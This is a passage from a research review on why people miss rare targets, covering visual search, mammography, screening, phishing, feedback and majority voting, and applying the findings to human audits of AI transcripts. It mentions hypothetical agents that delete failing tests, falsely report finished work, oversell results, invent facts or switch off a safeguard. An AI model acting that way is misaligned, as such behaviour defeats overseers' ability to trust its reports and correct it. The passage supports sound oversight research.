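Becker and colleagues tested this online with 193 participants, who looked for a T or an L among 24 similar shapes. One group saw 240 still displays, each for six seconds regardless of when the participant answered. The other group watched shapes drift across the screen for 24 minutes and pressed a key when they spotted a target. The analysis divided those 24 minutes into 240 six-second periods. A target appeared in either 10% or 40% of the displays or periods, and no participant received feedback on accuracy.

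Participants found fewer targets in the moving display than in the still ones, but rarity reduced detection by about as much in both. In a second experiment, every participant looked for both letters at once, with one letter appearing in 10% of displays or periods and the other in 40%. Participants again missed the rarer letter more often, to a similar degree in still and moving displays. Quitting early should make people miss both letters, so it cannot explain why they missed one more than the other.

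Becker and colleagues instead propose an activation threshold, which is how closely an object must resemble the target to attract a closer look. In their account, this threshold rises when the target is rare. This could explain why people fail to inspect rare targets even when they have time left. It could also explain the earlier eye-tracking data, because the targets that nobody looked at may have failed to attract attention, rather than being missed only because the observer quit before reaching them. However, the experiments did not measure the activation threshold directly. They show that the effect can occur without quitting, but quitting may still contribute when observers are free to quit.

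### Vigilance and wandering attention

The low-prevalence effect resembles the vigilance decrement, which is the decline in detection as people spend longer on a monotonous task. However, the low-prevalence effect is a difference in detection between streams with many targets and streams with few, so it can appear even in a short session. The vigilance decrement can occur within a session without any change in prevalence.

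Performance can decline over a session in the same task where observers miss more targets because they are rare. In vigilance experiments from the 1960s, Colquhoun and Baddeley showed observers a series of arrays of circles and asked them to respond whenever one circle was slightly larger than the others. Observers missed a greater share of the larger circles when fewer arrays contained one. This effect depends on how often signals occur, and would hold even if performance stayed constant throughout the session.

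Showing observers a common and a rare target in the same stream is a good way to separate the effect of rarity from that of general alertness. In *Target-rate effect in continuous visual search*, Chan and Chan (2022) had observers watch a continuously changing display for two target features that appeared at different rates. The observers missed the rarer one more often and responded to it more slowly. A tired or bored observer should do worse on both targets, so fatigue alone cannot explain the difference.

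A later study by Peltier and Becker, *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, compared 141 people's search results with their scores on a separate 15-minute vigilance test. The vigilance scores had a correlation of only 0.29 with accuracy in the search for rare targets. The time people spent on displays without a target predicted accuracy far better, with a correlation of 0.79, as expected under the quitting-threshold account. But the vigilance result is weak evidence that sustained attention doesn't matter. The score measured the change in performance from the first quarter of the test to the last, and performance improved slightly on average, so the score is a poor measure of who tires easily.

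In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) give inattention a much larger role. They had 60 people search for a T among Ls 1,420 times, with targets in either 10% or 50% of the displays and no feedback. After one in four searches, participants said whether they had been thinking about the task or about something else. People missed more targets when their minds had wandered. In most of the statistical comparisons, adding prevalence to a model that already included mind wandering improved its predictions little or not at all.

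Taken at face value, this would leave little for either threshold to explain. Dewis and colleagues conclude only that rarity probably acts partly through mind wandering and partly directly. They note that some competing models fitted almost equally well, and that asking about attention so often may have kept people focused.

The experimenters measured mind wandering but did not control it, so they can't be sure that it caused the misses. Participants also reported more mind wandering at low prevalence, but the difference was clear only after displays that contained a target. They could not have known beforehand which displays those were, so a real difference in attention should have appeared after the others too. Finding a target may make people more inclined to say that they were concentrating. In that case, the hits and misses would have caused some of the self-reports that are supposed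 to explain them.

Mind wandering also can't explain the quick searches that led Wolfe and Van Wert to propose a quitting threshold. Participants took longer to answer "absent" when their minds wandered, but rarity made "absent" answers faster overall. Mind wandering may still help to explain why people look at a target without recognizing it.

None of these theories explains why people differ so much under the same conditions. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes an earlier experiment by Schwark and colleagues in which 3 of 40 observers found none of the rare targets and 8 found all of them. Among Peltier and Becker's 141 observers, five measures (visual working memory, attentional control, vigilance, a personality trait, and accuracy when targets were common) together accounted for just over half of the variation in accuracy. The theories describe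 how a typical observer's thresholds change with prevalence, but they give little basis for predicting how many cases a particular reader will miss. This is a serious limitation when only one or two people read the sample.

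## Studies of working screeners and large records of searches

Most of the evidence so far comes from untrained volunteers, who lost nothing if they missed a picture of a hammer. Professionals such as radiologists have years of training and know that a missed cancer can kill. Most studies of professionals suggest that training and high stakes don't eliminate the low-prevalence effect, though there are exceptions. An organization therefore probably couldn't avoid the effect just by hiring experienced reviewers and making sure they knew how much the work mattered.

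### The same mammograms in the clinic and in a test session

Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, measured misses during ordinary clinical work. They chose mammograms from 50 women with cancer and 50 without. Some of the cancers had been found at screening. For the others, they used mammograms taken a year or two before diagnosis, which a radiologist had passed as normal although the cancer was visible in hindsight. Over nine months, they added the cases to a large hospital's normal reading queue under fictitious names and records. Each case went to one of 14 radiologists with 5 to 30 years of experience. The planted cases raised the prevalence of cancer in the queue from about 0.3% to about 1%.

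Nine months after the last of these readings, six of the 14 radiologists read all 100 cases in a laboratory session of about three hours. Half of the cases were now cancers, and the readers knew they were in a study.

In the clinic, the radiologists missed 15 of the 50 cancers, or 30%. In the session, they missed 12% of the same cancers on average. They raised fewer false alarms in the clinic (20% against 27%), but that difference was not statistically significant. In the session, all six readers found seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic, and at least one reader found each of the other eight. The result for those eight is less impressive, because six people had a chance to find each cancer in the session and only one had in the clinic.

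The two settings also differed in ways other than prevalence. Evans and colleagues acknowledge this, and argue that radiologists should have been more motivated with apparently real patients, which would have reduced misses in the clinic. But a false alarm in the session had no consequences, while one in the clinic could bring a healthy woman back for more tests, and that difference alone might have made the readers more willing to report a doubtful case in the session. Clinical work may also involve more interruptions and time pressure.

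Taken at face value, the error rates correspond to a d′ of about 1.8 in the session and 1.4 in the clinic, so a criterion shift would explain only part of the extra misses. If d′ had stayed at 1.8, a shift large enough to cut false alarms from 27% to 20% would have raised misses only from 12% to about 17%. Something else, such as radiologists ending their search sooner or being distracted, would have to explain the rest of the rise to 30%. However, the clinical false alarm rate comes from only 50 healthy cases, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 11% to 33%. If it were 11%, a criterion shift alone would account for nearly all the extra misses.

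The miss rates are also uncertain. With 15 misses among 50 cancers, the clinical miss rate has a 95% confidence interval of about 19% to 44%. The published significance test also treats every reading as independent, but the readings in the session were six people's judgments of the same 50 cancers, so the evidence for a difference is somewhat weaker than the p-value (below 0.005) implies.

Wolfe suggests that low prevalence might cause half of all errors in breast screening. He reasons that the 30% miss rate for the planted cases is within the usual estimates of 20% to 30% for real screening, and was more than double the rate in the laboratory session. His figure is a reasonable guess rather than a measurement, because it attributes most of the gap between clinic and laboratory to prevalence. It also assumes that a set of fairly subtle cancers, some of which a radiologist had already missed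 once, is typical of the cancers in a screening program.

### Cytologists and airport screeners

An earlier experiment led by Karla Evans, published in 2011, was less clinically realistic but allowed a cleaner comparison because both of its conditions were tests. Cytologists who screen for cervical cancer judged microscope photographs of cells. Abnormal cells appeared in half of the photographs in one condition and in 2% or 5% in the other. One group, in Boston, rated each photograph on a four-point scale from normal to abnormal. The other, in South Wales, also marked where the abnormality was.

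| Readers | Prevalence when common | Prevalence when rare | Missed when common | Missed when rare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cytologists, Boston | 50% | 2% or 5% | 17% | 30% |
| Cytologists, South Wales | 50% | 2% or 5% | 27% | 42% |
| Radiologists, mammograms | 50% | about 1% | 12% | 30% |

The two groups of cytologists saw different photographs, so the higher miss rates in South Wales don't mean that its readers were worse. Within each group, misses rose by 13 to 15 percentage points when abnormal cells were rare. Both conditions were tests, so a difference between clinic and laboratory can't explain the rise, though it might for the mammograms. The task was simpler than the cytologists' normal work, however. Wolfe notes that a real smear can contain many thousands of cells, and the abnormal ones may be a small minority.

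These increases look smaller than those in experiments with students. On the scale used to calculate d′, the hit rate fell by about 0.4 for both groups of cytologists and 0.65 for the radiologists, compared with 0.95 for the volunteers in the 2005 experiment. Training may not explain the difference, because the images, the prevalences and the feedback also differed, and the meta-analysis by Caruso and colleagues found no significant difference between novices and professionals.

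Wolfe, Brunelli, Rubinstein and Horowitz studied newly trained airport screeners in 2013. Wolfe reports that the screeners showed the same kind of effect as the radiologists and cytologists, and the study's subtitle was "trained observers miss rare targets, too". This suggests that a training course doesn't remove the effect, but because the screeners were new, it doesn't show whether years at a checkpoint would.

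Buser (2023), in *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints*, describes a laboratory experiment in which airport screeners inspected X-ray images for an hour. The prevalence of threats varied during the task and between screeners. As in other studies, screeners missed a larger share of threats when threats were rarer. At work, screeners see more threats than passengers carry, because airports project fictitious threats onto about 1% to 4% of the images of real bags. Prevalence at a checkpoint is therefore closer to that in laboratory experiments than the rarity of real bombs would suggest.

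### Ultra-rare items in a phone game

None of these studies tested prevalence much below 1%. Stephen Mitroff and Adam Biggs, then both at Duke University, studied far rarer targets using records from December 2012 to March 2013 of *Airport Scanner*, a smartphone game about airport security. Its players looked for 78 kinds of prohibited item, from oversized bottles and scissors to guns and dynamite. Medical Xpress' *Screeners miss the really rare stuff* (2013), which reproduces Duke's press release, reports more than 20 million searches, while the Association for Psychological Science reports about 200 million. Even with the lower figure, an item that appeared in one search in a thousand would turn up some 20,000 times, so chance variation is hardly a concern.

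Players found 92% of the items in the most common frequency band but only 27% in the rarest, which contained 30 of the 78 kinds of item. Between these bands, detection followed a logarithmic curve, falling by about the same number of percentage points with each tenfold drop in frequency. *The Ultra-Rare-Item Effect* reports that this curve accounted for 92% of the variation in detection. The curve can't continue indefinitely, because a detection rate can't fall below zero, so it would be a mistake to extend it to something as rare as unsafe help with self-harm in ChatGPT replies.

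Half of all searches in the game contained a prohibited item, but particular items were rare. Mitroff argues, in the release carried by Medical Xpress, that the misses therefore had nothing to do with general vigilance or with how often players responded. A player who habitually passed every bag would have been wrong half the time. This fits the experiments in which observers looked for two targets at once and missed the rarer one more often. It suggests that people can stay alert to targets in general while missing an uncommon kind.

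Mitroff makes the same distinction for mammography, where a particular sign of cancer can be much rarer than cancer itself. The same may be true of misbehavior audits. Someone checking transcripts for 20 kinds of misbehavior may find some misbehavior fairly often but almost never see one particular kind. If readers behave like the players, often finding exaggerated success reports would not keep them ready to notice an agent switching off a safeguard. This is an inference from searches of luggage images, and nobody has tested it on transcripts.

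iHLS's *Rare Prohibited Items Harder to Detect by Airport Screening* says that Mitroff and Biggs analyzed only "elite" players, who had already come across all 78 items. Unlike many real searchers, these players should have known what the rare items looked like, so unfamiliarity probably doesn't explain most of the misses.

The game is otherwise a weak substitute for professional screening. Mitroff and Biggs did not test working airport screeners, as Smithsonian Magazine pointed out, and people playing on a phone risk only their score. The researchers also did not choose which items were rare, so the curve may partly reflect how hard the rare items were to recognize. To rule that out, an experiment would have to make the same item common for some players and rare for others.

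Wolfe (2022), in *How one block of trials influences the next*, had 803 users of an image-labeling app judge whether skin lesions were melanomas or harmless moles, in blocks where either 50% or 20% were melanomas. When the app told users whether each answer was right, they missed a larger share of the melanomas in the 20% blocks. But 20% is over a hundred times the rate at which the rarest items appeared in the game Mitroff and Biggs studied, so this result doesn't confirm the steep fall in detection they found.

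### Why rating curves can hide the effect

Gur and colleagues reported in 2003 that prevalence had no significant effect on radiologists' accuracy in a laboratory reading. This seems to conflict with the results from mammograms and cell photographs because the studies measured accuracy differently. According to Evans and colleagues, Gur's team compared the area under the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve.

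To produce such a curve, each reader rates their confidence that each image shows disease. The researchers then choose a cutoff, count every image rated above it as a "yes", and calculate the hit rate and the false alarm rate. They repeat this for every possible cutoff, and each pair of rates gives one point on the curve. The area under the curve equals the chance that the reader rates a randomly chosen diseased image above a randomly chosen healthy one, counting ties as half. An area of 0.5 means the reader does no better than guessing, and an area of 1 means the reader rates every diseased image above every healthy one.

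The area depends only on the order of the ratings. Suppose rarity makes a reader slightly less confident about every image, and a suspicious shadow that would have been rated 70 out of 100 is now rated 55. If all the ratings fall but keep their order, the area is unchanged. But if the reader calls patients back only for ratings above 60, the patient with the shadow is no longer called back. In the standard model, an observer with a d′ of 2 has an area of 0.92 with any criterion, whether that observer misses 16% of targets or 54%.

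Gur and colleagues reanalyzed their data in 2008 and found that the readers' confidence ratings did change with prevalence, in a way consistent with a criterion shift. Their results therefore support the view that people can tell targets from harmless items about as well when targets are rare, but they are not evidence that radiologists find the same share of cancers when cancers are rare. Hospitals and auditors act on yes-or-no decisions, so they should care about the share found.

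Rating curves have an advantage over d′, because the usual formula for d′ assumes that evidence varies equally for targets and harmless items. According to Buser, studies of X-ray baggage images indicate that it varies more for targets. If so, a criterion shift changes the hit rate less than the formula predicts, and d′ appears to rise as the criterion becomes more conservative. With the degree of inequality that Buser cites, a drop in false alarms from 7% to 0.8% would raise d′ by nearly 0.4 with no real improvement in discriminability. An unchanged d′ at low prevalence could therefore hide a modest loss of discriminability. This problem doesn't affect Gur's null result on the ROC area, though a lack of statistical significance doesn't rule out a small loss.

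### Radiologists who missed fewer of the rare lesions

Nakashima, Kobayashi and colleagues (2013) counted misses directly in *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading*, so their result is harder to reconcile with the others. Ten radiologists from the University of Tokyo Hospital and ten young adults with no medical training each looked at 2,000 lung CT images, in four sessions of 500. Half of the images contained one lesion: a bulla (an air pocket, usually of no medical importance when it occurs alone), a ground-glass nodule (which can be an early cancer), or an established cancer. Each image stayed on the screen for at most one second. Participants pressed a key to say which lesion they had seen or that there was none, and were not told how common each kind was.

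| Lesion | Share of images | Missed by novices | Missed by radiologists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bulla | 40% | 6.7% | 4.3% |
| Ground-glass nodule | 8% | 8.7% | 1.7% |
| Cancer | 2% | 11.5% | 1.5% |

The radiologists missed the rare, serious lesions less often than the common, harmless one. The novices' miss rates rose as the lesions became rarer, consistent with the low-prevalence effect, but the differences were not statistically significant. With only ten novices, the study could easily have missed a real effect of that size.

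Nakashima and colleagues offer two main explanations. The first is that participants had to name the lesion, so they had four possible answers, and none was nearly always right. Rich and colleagues had found that the effect disappeared in a letter search when observers chose among four answers. The second is that radiologists know which lesions matter. Novices in earlier experiments kept missing rare targets even when told that finding them was very important, so Nakashima and colleagues think this knowledge has to come from experience.

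However, the lesions that differed in rarity also differed in seriousness and appearance. Bullae were black circles, nodules gray and cancers white. Radiologists often don't mention a single bulla even when they see one, and they might have carried this habit into the experiment. That would explain why bullae, the common lesion, had the highest miss rate, even if rarity does increase misses.

The lesions were also easy to see. The team inserted them into healthy images and made them clearly larger than the surrounding blood vessels, so that novices could recognize them. The radiologists' d′ was around 4.6, compared with roughly 1.4 to 1.8 for the mammograms. They missed only about six of the 400 cancers they were shown, so the result is weak evidence about lesions that are hard to tell from normal tissue. Experienced radiologists missed 30% of the subtle breast cancer cases planted in their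 queue, even though they knew how serious the disease is.

A third difference is that "no lesion" was the right answer only half of the time. The phone game was similar in this respect, and the two sets of results are more compatible than they first appear. At 2% prevalence, the cancers fall within the game's more common band, where players missed 8% of the items, not far from the novices' 11.5%. Detection in the game fell steeply at much lower frequencies. Still, a mixture of targets doesn't always protect the rare ones. Nakashima and colleagues describe one of the 2007 baggage experiments by Wolfe's team, in which half of the bags were likewise empty and four kinds of target appeared at rates from 34% down to 1%. Observers missed the rare kinds more often, although the team did not test that difference statistically.

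Over the four sessions of the lung experiment, the novices' false alarm rate fell from 9.0% to 2.0%, while their miss rate began and ended at about 5%. Nakashima and colleagues suggest that the novices were mainly learning what a healthy lung looks like. If so, practice may make inexperienced reviewers better at dismissing harmless items without helping them find more real targets.

### What field studies can measure

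Planting cases in a real queue preserves conditions that a laboratory session leaves out, including habits formed over years, the normal workload and the belief that a patient's life may depend on the answer. However, it cannot isolate the effect of prevalence. Evans and colleagues point out that raising the prevalence of cancer in a clinic to even 10% would alert the radiologists at once. Reproducing a prevalence near 1% in the laboratory would require radiologists to read thousands of normal mammograms. Evans and colleagues suggest that a future study could plant the same cases both in screening and in the follow-up clinic, where cancer is much more common. The readers would then be doing real work in both settings, but the settings would still differ in ways other than prevalence.

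Readers in a field study usually know that someone is testing them. All 14 radiologists had consented to the study, and whenever one tried to file an abnormal report on a planted case, the team revealed that the case was not real. None reported recognizing a planted case as out of place, but knowing that some were in the queue may have made them more careful. If it did, the miss rate for such cancers in normal practice is higher than 30%.

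The planted cases are also the only ones where researchers know the right answer immediately. In the other cases, a miss comes to light only if the cancer is found later. The European screening recommendations in *ESR Essentials* say that cancers diagnosed between screening rounds, traditionally counted as misses, make up about 15% to 40% of cancers in a screened population. Reviewers looking back can see 30% to 50% of cancers on the previous mammogram, but knowing where a cancer later appeared makes it easier to spot. Evans and colleagues note that estimates of the miss rate from such reviews range from 10% to 35%, depending partly on whether the reviewer has seen the later image.

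An auditor of AI conversations has even less information. If an AI falsely claims to have finished a coding task, the broken code may eventually expose the claim, but people may never notice a fact invented in a chat.

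## Experiments on reading and classifying, and the role of feedback

In most of the experiments described so far, people looked for an object in a picture. An auditor of AI conversations reads a whole item and decides whether it belongs to a category, such as overselling, whose boundary may be vague. Experiments on classifying whole items are closer to that job, although only a few used text. Their results also complicate the prediction for audits, because under some conditions people report more doubtful cases when targets are rare, rather than fewer.

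### Rare attacks in email

*Hacking The Human* (Sawyer and Hancock, 2018) tested whether email attacks are more likely to succeed when they are rare. Participants did simulated clerical work with 300 emails, some of which contained sensitive personal information. Attacks made up 1%, 5% or 20% of the emails, and were significantly more likely to succeed at 1%. Accuracy fell roughly logarithmically as attacks became rarer, much as detection did in the airport game.

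The result is less precise than it sounds because, at 1% prevalence, 300 emails contain only three attacks, and a participant's miss rate can only be 0%, 33%, 67% or 100%. Three levels of prevalence are also too few to establish the shape of a curve.

Sawyer and Hancock describe a "prevalence paradox": as automatic filters stop more email attacks, people become more likely to miss the ones that get through. If people read AI transcripts the way they read these emails, they could likewise miss a larger share of misbehavior as it becomes rarer.

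However, *An Exploration of the Low Prevalence Effect During Phising Detection* (Wei, 2023), a master's thesis, found no such effect. Wei used real emails and assigned participants to one of four groups, in which 1%, 3%, 5% or 20% of the emails were phishing attempts. The groups did not differ significantly in discriminability, criterion or miss rate. This doesn't rule out an effect, since the 1% group saw so few phishing emails that its miss rate is hard to measure. The tasks also differed, as Wei's participants only had to spot phishing, whereas Sawyer and Hancock's had clerical work to do and may have had less attention to spare.

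### When the category widens

*Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment* (Levari, Gilbert and colleagues, 2018) reports what looks like the opposite of the low-prevalence effect. Participants saw 1,000 dots, one at a time, ranging from very purple to very blue, and said whether each was blue. For some participants, the share of dots from the blue half of the range fell from 50% to 6% after the first 200. By the end, they were calling dots blue that they had earlier called not blue. Participants for whom the share stayed at 50% didn't change their answers in this way.

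Levari and colleagues call this prevalence-induced concept change. They found the same effect with 800 computer-generated faces that ranged from harmless to threatening. When threatening faces became rare, participants began to judge milder faces to be threatening.

Their last experiment used text. The team wrote 381 short proposals for scientific studies on human volunteers, averaging about 25 words each. They recruited 361 people online to rate a selection of the proposals on a seven-point scale, from studies that should definitely not go ahead to studies that definitely should. A proposal counted as ethical if its average rating was above 6, ambiguous if it was above 4 and up to 6, and unethical if it was 4 or below. From each group, the team kept the proposals on which raters agreed most, for a total of 273.

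In one ethical proposal, researchers would ask participants to list cities they would like to visit. In an ambiguous one, they would give participants a plant that causes itching and tell them it relieves itching. In an unethical one, they would ask participants to lick frozen human feces and then use mouthwash.

Eighty-four Harvard students then acted as members of an ethics board and approved or rejected 240 proposals, with no time limit. They knew that the mix of proposals might vary. For half of the students, a third of the proposals were unethical throughout. For the others, the unethical share was a third for the first 96 proposals, fell in steps over the next 72, and was about 4% for the last 72. Levari and colleagues compared the first 48 decisions with the last 48. Students who saw fewer unethical proposals became more likely to reject ambiguous ones, while the other group rejected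 ambiguous ones about as often as before.

This experiment separates judgment from search unusually well. A reader can hardly overlook the itching plant in a proposal of three short sentences, so the change must have come from how students judged what they had read. But each student saw only about three unethical proposals among the last 72, too few to show whether students also approved more of the clearly bad ones. The ambiguous proposals had no correct answer, so the experiment shows that students' standards changed but doesn't show that their later decisions were worse.

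If a reader's standard changes during an audit, that is a problem whether the stricter or the looser standard is correct. A reader who has just seen several agents delete failing tests might accept an overly cheerful summary as normal. After weeks without any deleted tests, the same reader might label that summary as overselling. The audit would then show a steady rate of misbehavior even though agents were behaving better.

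In another experiment with dots, Levari and colleagues told participants beforehand that blue dots would become less common, but participants still widened the category. They also widened it when the researchers asked them to keep their answers consistent and offered a bonus to the most consistent.

### Why feedback changes the direction

Levari worked with some of the researchers who study rare targets in visual search to explain the contradiction (Lyu, Levari and colleagues, 2021, *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*). They noticed that Levari's participants never learned whether their answers were right, while observers in many search experiments learned this after every display. They repeated the dot experiment online, and each participant judged 600 dots with feedback after each one and 600 without feedback. In each set, the prevalence of blue dropped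 from 50% to 10% after 200 dots.

With feedback, the 51 participants in the analysis called fewer dots blue when blue was rare, as in the low-prevalence effect. Without feedback, they called more dots blue. Discriminability stayed about the same in both cases, so the difference was in their criterion for calling a dot blue.

Lyu and colleagues suggest that people monitor different things in the two situations. Suppose an observer misjudges 20% of blue dots and 20% of purple ones:

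| In 100 dots | Half are blue | One in 10 is blue |
|---|---|---|
| Blue dots missed | 10 | 2 |
| Purple dots called blue | 10 | 18 |
| Total "blue" answers | 50 | 26 |

With feedback, the observer learns that nine out of ten errors are now false alarms and becomes stricter about saying "blue" to avoid them. Without feedback, the observer notices only that "blue" answers have fallen by half. This could mean that blue dots are rarer or that the observer has become too strict. An observer who suspects they have become too strict will start saying "blue" more often.

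Albrecht and Spektor (2025), in *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change*, discuss another possible reason for the widening. Range-frequency theory holds that people judge an item partly by its rank among the items they have recently seen. When a third of proposals are ethical, a third ambiguous and a third unethical, a typical ambiguous proposal is worse than about half of the rest. If only 4% are unethical and the others are evenly split, the same proposal is worse than about 72%, so it looks more objectionable. The paper cites later work by Levari in which the effect shrank or disappeared when the remaining targets covered a wider range. The theory explains the widening without assuming that people keep track of their own answers, but it doesn't by itself explain why feedback reverses the effect.

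Feedback has repeatedly produced the conservative shift that Lyu and colleagues found, and the meta-analysis by Caruso and colleagues found larger shifts in visual search when people got feedback. Lyu and colleagues' other finding, widening without feedback, is less reliable. In their own second experiment, which used shapes ranging from bumpy to rounded, widening occurred only in people who had not already done the task with feedback. In Wolfe's skin-lesion study with users of a labeling app, the criterion moved slightly toward widening without feedback, but the change was not statistically significant.

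The results are similar when people compare faces. Papesh, Heisick and Warner (2018), in *The persistent low-prevalence effect in unfamiliar face-matching*, asked people whether two photographs showed the same person, and treated mismatched pairs as the targets. Rarity affected the answers only when people received feedback after each pair. In later experiments, people who rarely saw mismatches quickly became conservative about reporting them, with the shift present by the second set of 50 pairs.

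In *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells*, Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe (2025) asked novices and professionals to judge whether white blood cells were blasts, abnormal cells that are often a sign of leukemia. They did not tell participants how common blasts would be. With feedback, both the 25 novices and the 21 professionals became more conservative about calling a cell a blast when prevalence fell from 50% to 20%, though the professionals shifted less. Without feedback, neither group's criterion changed reliably.

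In that study, some of the professionals first did the task without feedback, and they were strict about calling a cell a blast from the start, even though half of the cells were blasts. Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe suggest that they may have brought the habit from clinical work, where abnormal cells may be less common. Novices who began with feedback were also strict at the end of that part, when 20% of the cells were blasts, and they stayed strict after the feedback stopped and half of the cells were blasts again. Audit reviewers who learn the job on realistic samples, with a supervisor correcting each answer, might also stay strict after the corrections end.

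Feedback may also affect how long people look. In Cox's letter searches, observers who received feedback spent less time on displays without a target when targets were rare. Observers who received no feedback showed no reliable change in search time.

### Road hazards with full, partial and no feedback

An experiment on driving gives more detail because it included a third kind of feedback. Kosovicheva, Wolfe and Wolfe (2022), in *Taking prevalence effects on the road*, showed licensed drivers dashboard-camera clips lasting a third of a second and asked whether each one contained a hazard, such as a pedestrian in the road or a car braking suddenly. Hazards appeared in 50% of the clips in one session and 4% in the other. Before the 4% session, drivers read that hazards would be relatively rare.

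| Feedback on individual clips | Missed when half had a hazard | Missed when one in 25 had a hazard |
|---|---|---|
| After every clip | 18.2% | 39.7% |
| Only after a missed hazard | 16.1% | 25.6% |
| None | 23.6% | 26.6% |

The miss rate more than doubled when drivers received feedback after every clip. It rose by three percentage points without feedback, which was not statistically significant. The increase was in between when drivers were told only about their misses, as expected if feedback about false alarms makes people less willing to report a hazard. The differences between the rows are uncertain because each row comes from a different group of 16 drivers, and each driver saw only 20 hazards in the 4% session.

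A small effect may have remained without feedback. *Highly dangerous road hazards are not immune from the low prevalence effect* (Song and Wolfe, 2024) combined these data with danger ratings from 48 other drivers. It found that drivers reported fewer hazards at low prevalence at every level of danger, with or without feedback, although the difference was much smaller without it. The paper reanalyzes the same answers, so it isn't an independent replication. It suggests that people miss even obviously dangerous cases more often when hazards are rare, which matters to an auditor who assumes that reviewers will at least catch the worst misbehavior.

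### Missing half the targets without feedback

The low-prevalence effect can occur without feedback, as Fleck and Mitroff's search for tools showed. Results with blood cells show how many targets people can miss without feedback. In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026) reanalyzed data that Trueblood and colleagues published in 2021. In one experiment, 57 students practiced with feedback and then classified cells as cancerous or healthy without it. Before each block of 80 cells, the experimenters told the students what percentage would be cancerous.

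All the students began with two blocks in which 50% of the cells were cancerous. One group then did 12 blocks at 10%, and the other did 12 at 90%. At 10%, the students missed an average of 51.1% of the cancerous cells. At 90%, they called more than half of the healthy cells cancerous. Fatigue can't easily explain both results, because tired students should make more of both types of error, whereas each group mostly mistook the rarer cells for the more common ones. In a companion experiment, 39 students did blocks at 25%, 50% and 75% in random order, and the miss rate again rose as cancerous cells became rarer.

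Participants in Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe's study judged the same kind of cells without feedback and showed no such shift. The most obvious difference is that they didn't know the prevalence, which fits Caruso and colleagues' suggestion that feedback works by showing people how rare targets are. But they also had different training, and their lowest prevalence was 20%.

### Why a majority vote can make it worse

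Organizations that need reliable labels often have several people judge each item and take the majority answer. This works if most people get the item right. Suppose each reader has a probability p of recognizing a particular target, and the readers judge independently. Three readers will outvote a miss if all three recognize the target, which has probability p³, or if exactly two do, which has probability 3p²(1 − p). The chance that the majority is right is therefore

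p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

Subtracting p gives the gain from using three readers instead of one:

p(1 − p)(2p − 1)

The last factor is negative whenever p is below one half, so the vote then does worse than a single reader. At the students' average hit rate of 48.9%, three readers would find 48.4% of the targets. The loss is tiny there, but it grows as targets become somewhat harder, and adding more readers makes it larger:

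| Chance that one reader finds the target | Majority of three | Majority of seven |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 78% | 87% |
| 60% | 65% | 71% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 40% | 35% | 29% |
| 30% | 22% | 13% |

Epping and colleagues checked this against the students' answers. For each cell they drew one, three, five or seven judgments at random, took the majority, and repeated the process 100 times. In almost every condition, larger groups made fewer errors of both kinds. The exceptions were misses at 10% prevalence and false alarms at 90%, which both became more common as the group grew.

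The formula applies to each target separately, so an average hit rate above 50% doesn't guarantee that voting finds more of them. Suppose half the cases in an audit are blatant and half are subtle, and each reader has a 90% chance of spotting a blatant case and a 30% chance of spotting a subtle one. One reader finds 60% of all cases on average. A majority of three finds 59%, because it catches nearly all of the blatant cases but only 22% of the subtle ones. With seven readers, the total falls to 56%. Voting still removes many false alarms, but an audit that uses it to confirm subtle misbehavior could discard most of what individual readers noticed.

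### What auditors are likely to do

Like most auditors, people in several of these experiments judged items without learning whether they were right, and they didn't all react to rarity in the same way:

| Task without item-by-item feedback | What people knew about prevalence | What they did when targets were rare |
|---|---|---|
| Blue dots, Levari and colleagues | Blue dots would become less common | Counted more doubtful dots |
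| Research proposals, Levari and colleagues | The mix might vary | Rejected more ambiguous proposals |
| Blood cells, Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe | Nothing | No reliable change |
| Road hazards, Kosovicheva and colleagues | Hazards would be rare | No reliable change in misses |
| Tools among objects, Fleck and Mitroff | Prevalence was high, medium or low | Missed more |
| Blood cells, Epping and colleagues | The exact percentage | Missed more |

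People who know a specific figure seem more likely to become conservative than people with only a general idea. The category seems more likely to widen when no fact settles the answer, as with the color of a purplish dot or the ethics of a harmless lie. Six results from such different tasks can't establish either point, and nobody has varied both factors in one experiment.

If the pattern holds for transcripts, a reviewer who has read that earlier audits found misbehavior in 2% of sessions will probably want more evidence before flagging a session. A reviewer who has a loose definition of misbehavior and hasn't seen such a figure may instead start counting milder cases as misbehavior, particularly if serious ones have become less frequent since the work began.

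Reviewers can also estimate for themselves how common misbehavior is. In *Counterfactual Reasoning Underlies the Learning of Priors in Decision Making*, Zylberberg, Wolpert and Shadlen (2018) studied judgments about moving dots and proposed that people can learn a base rate from their own decisions, without feedback. Someone who confidently passes 200 conversations in a row will conclude that misbehavior is rare, whatever they were told beforehand. A less confident reviewer who passes the same 200 might instead suspect that they have been too lenient.

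The little feedback auditors receive is often one-sided. If a colleague double-checks only the flagged conversations, the reviewer hears about false alarms but almost never about misses. By Lyu and colleagues' reasoning, this should make reviewers less willing to flag conversations, perhaps even more than full feedback would. None of these experiments tested feedback on false alarms alone, but the drivers who heard only about their misses showed a smaller low-prevalence effect, which is consistent with that reasoning.

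Both tendencies could occur in the same audit, because noticing something and deciding what to call it are separate steps. A reviewer could skim past the one line in which an agent deletes a test, and also label a slightly optimistic summary as overselling. The overall rate could then look stable, because the extra mild cases would offset some of the missed serious ones.

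## Studies of people and AI models checking AI work

No published experiment appears to have varied how common misbehavior is in the AI conversations people read. Researchers have varied how common targets are in pictures, emails and short research proposals. Epping and colleagues studied labeling for AI systems, but their labelers judged blood cells. Other researchers have asked people to find lies or errors in AI work, but kept the share of bad items fixed. Any claim about how rarity affects people reading transcripts therefore has to combine the experiments on prevalence with the studies of people checking AI work.

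The time required may be one reason for the gap. At 1% prevalence and five minutes per transcript, a reader would need about 167 hours to come across 20 cases of misbehavior. Judging single chat replies at 15 seconds each would cut that to about eight hours, so an experiment with short conversations looks feasible.

### Spotting deception when it is common

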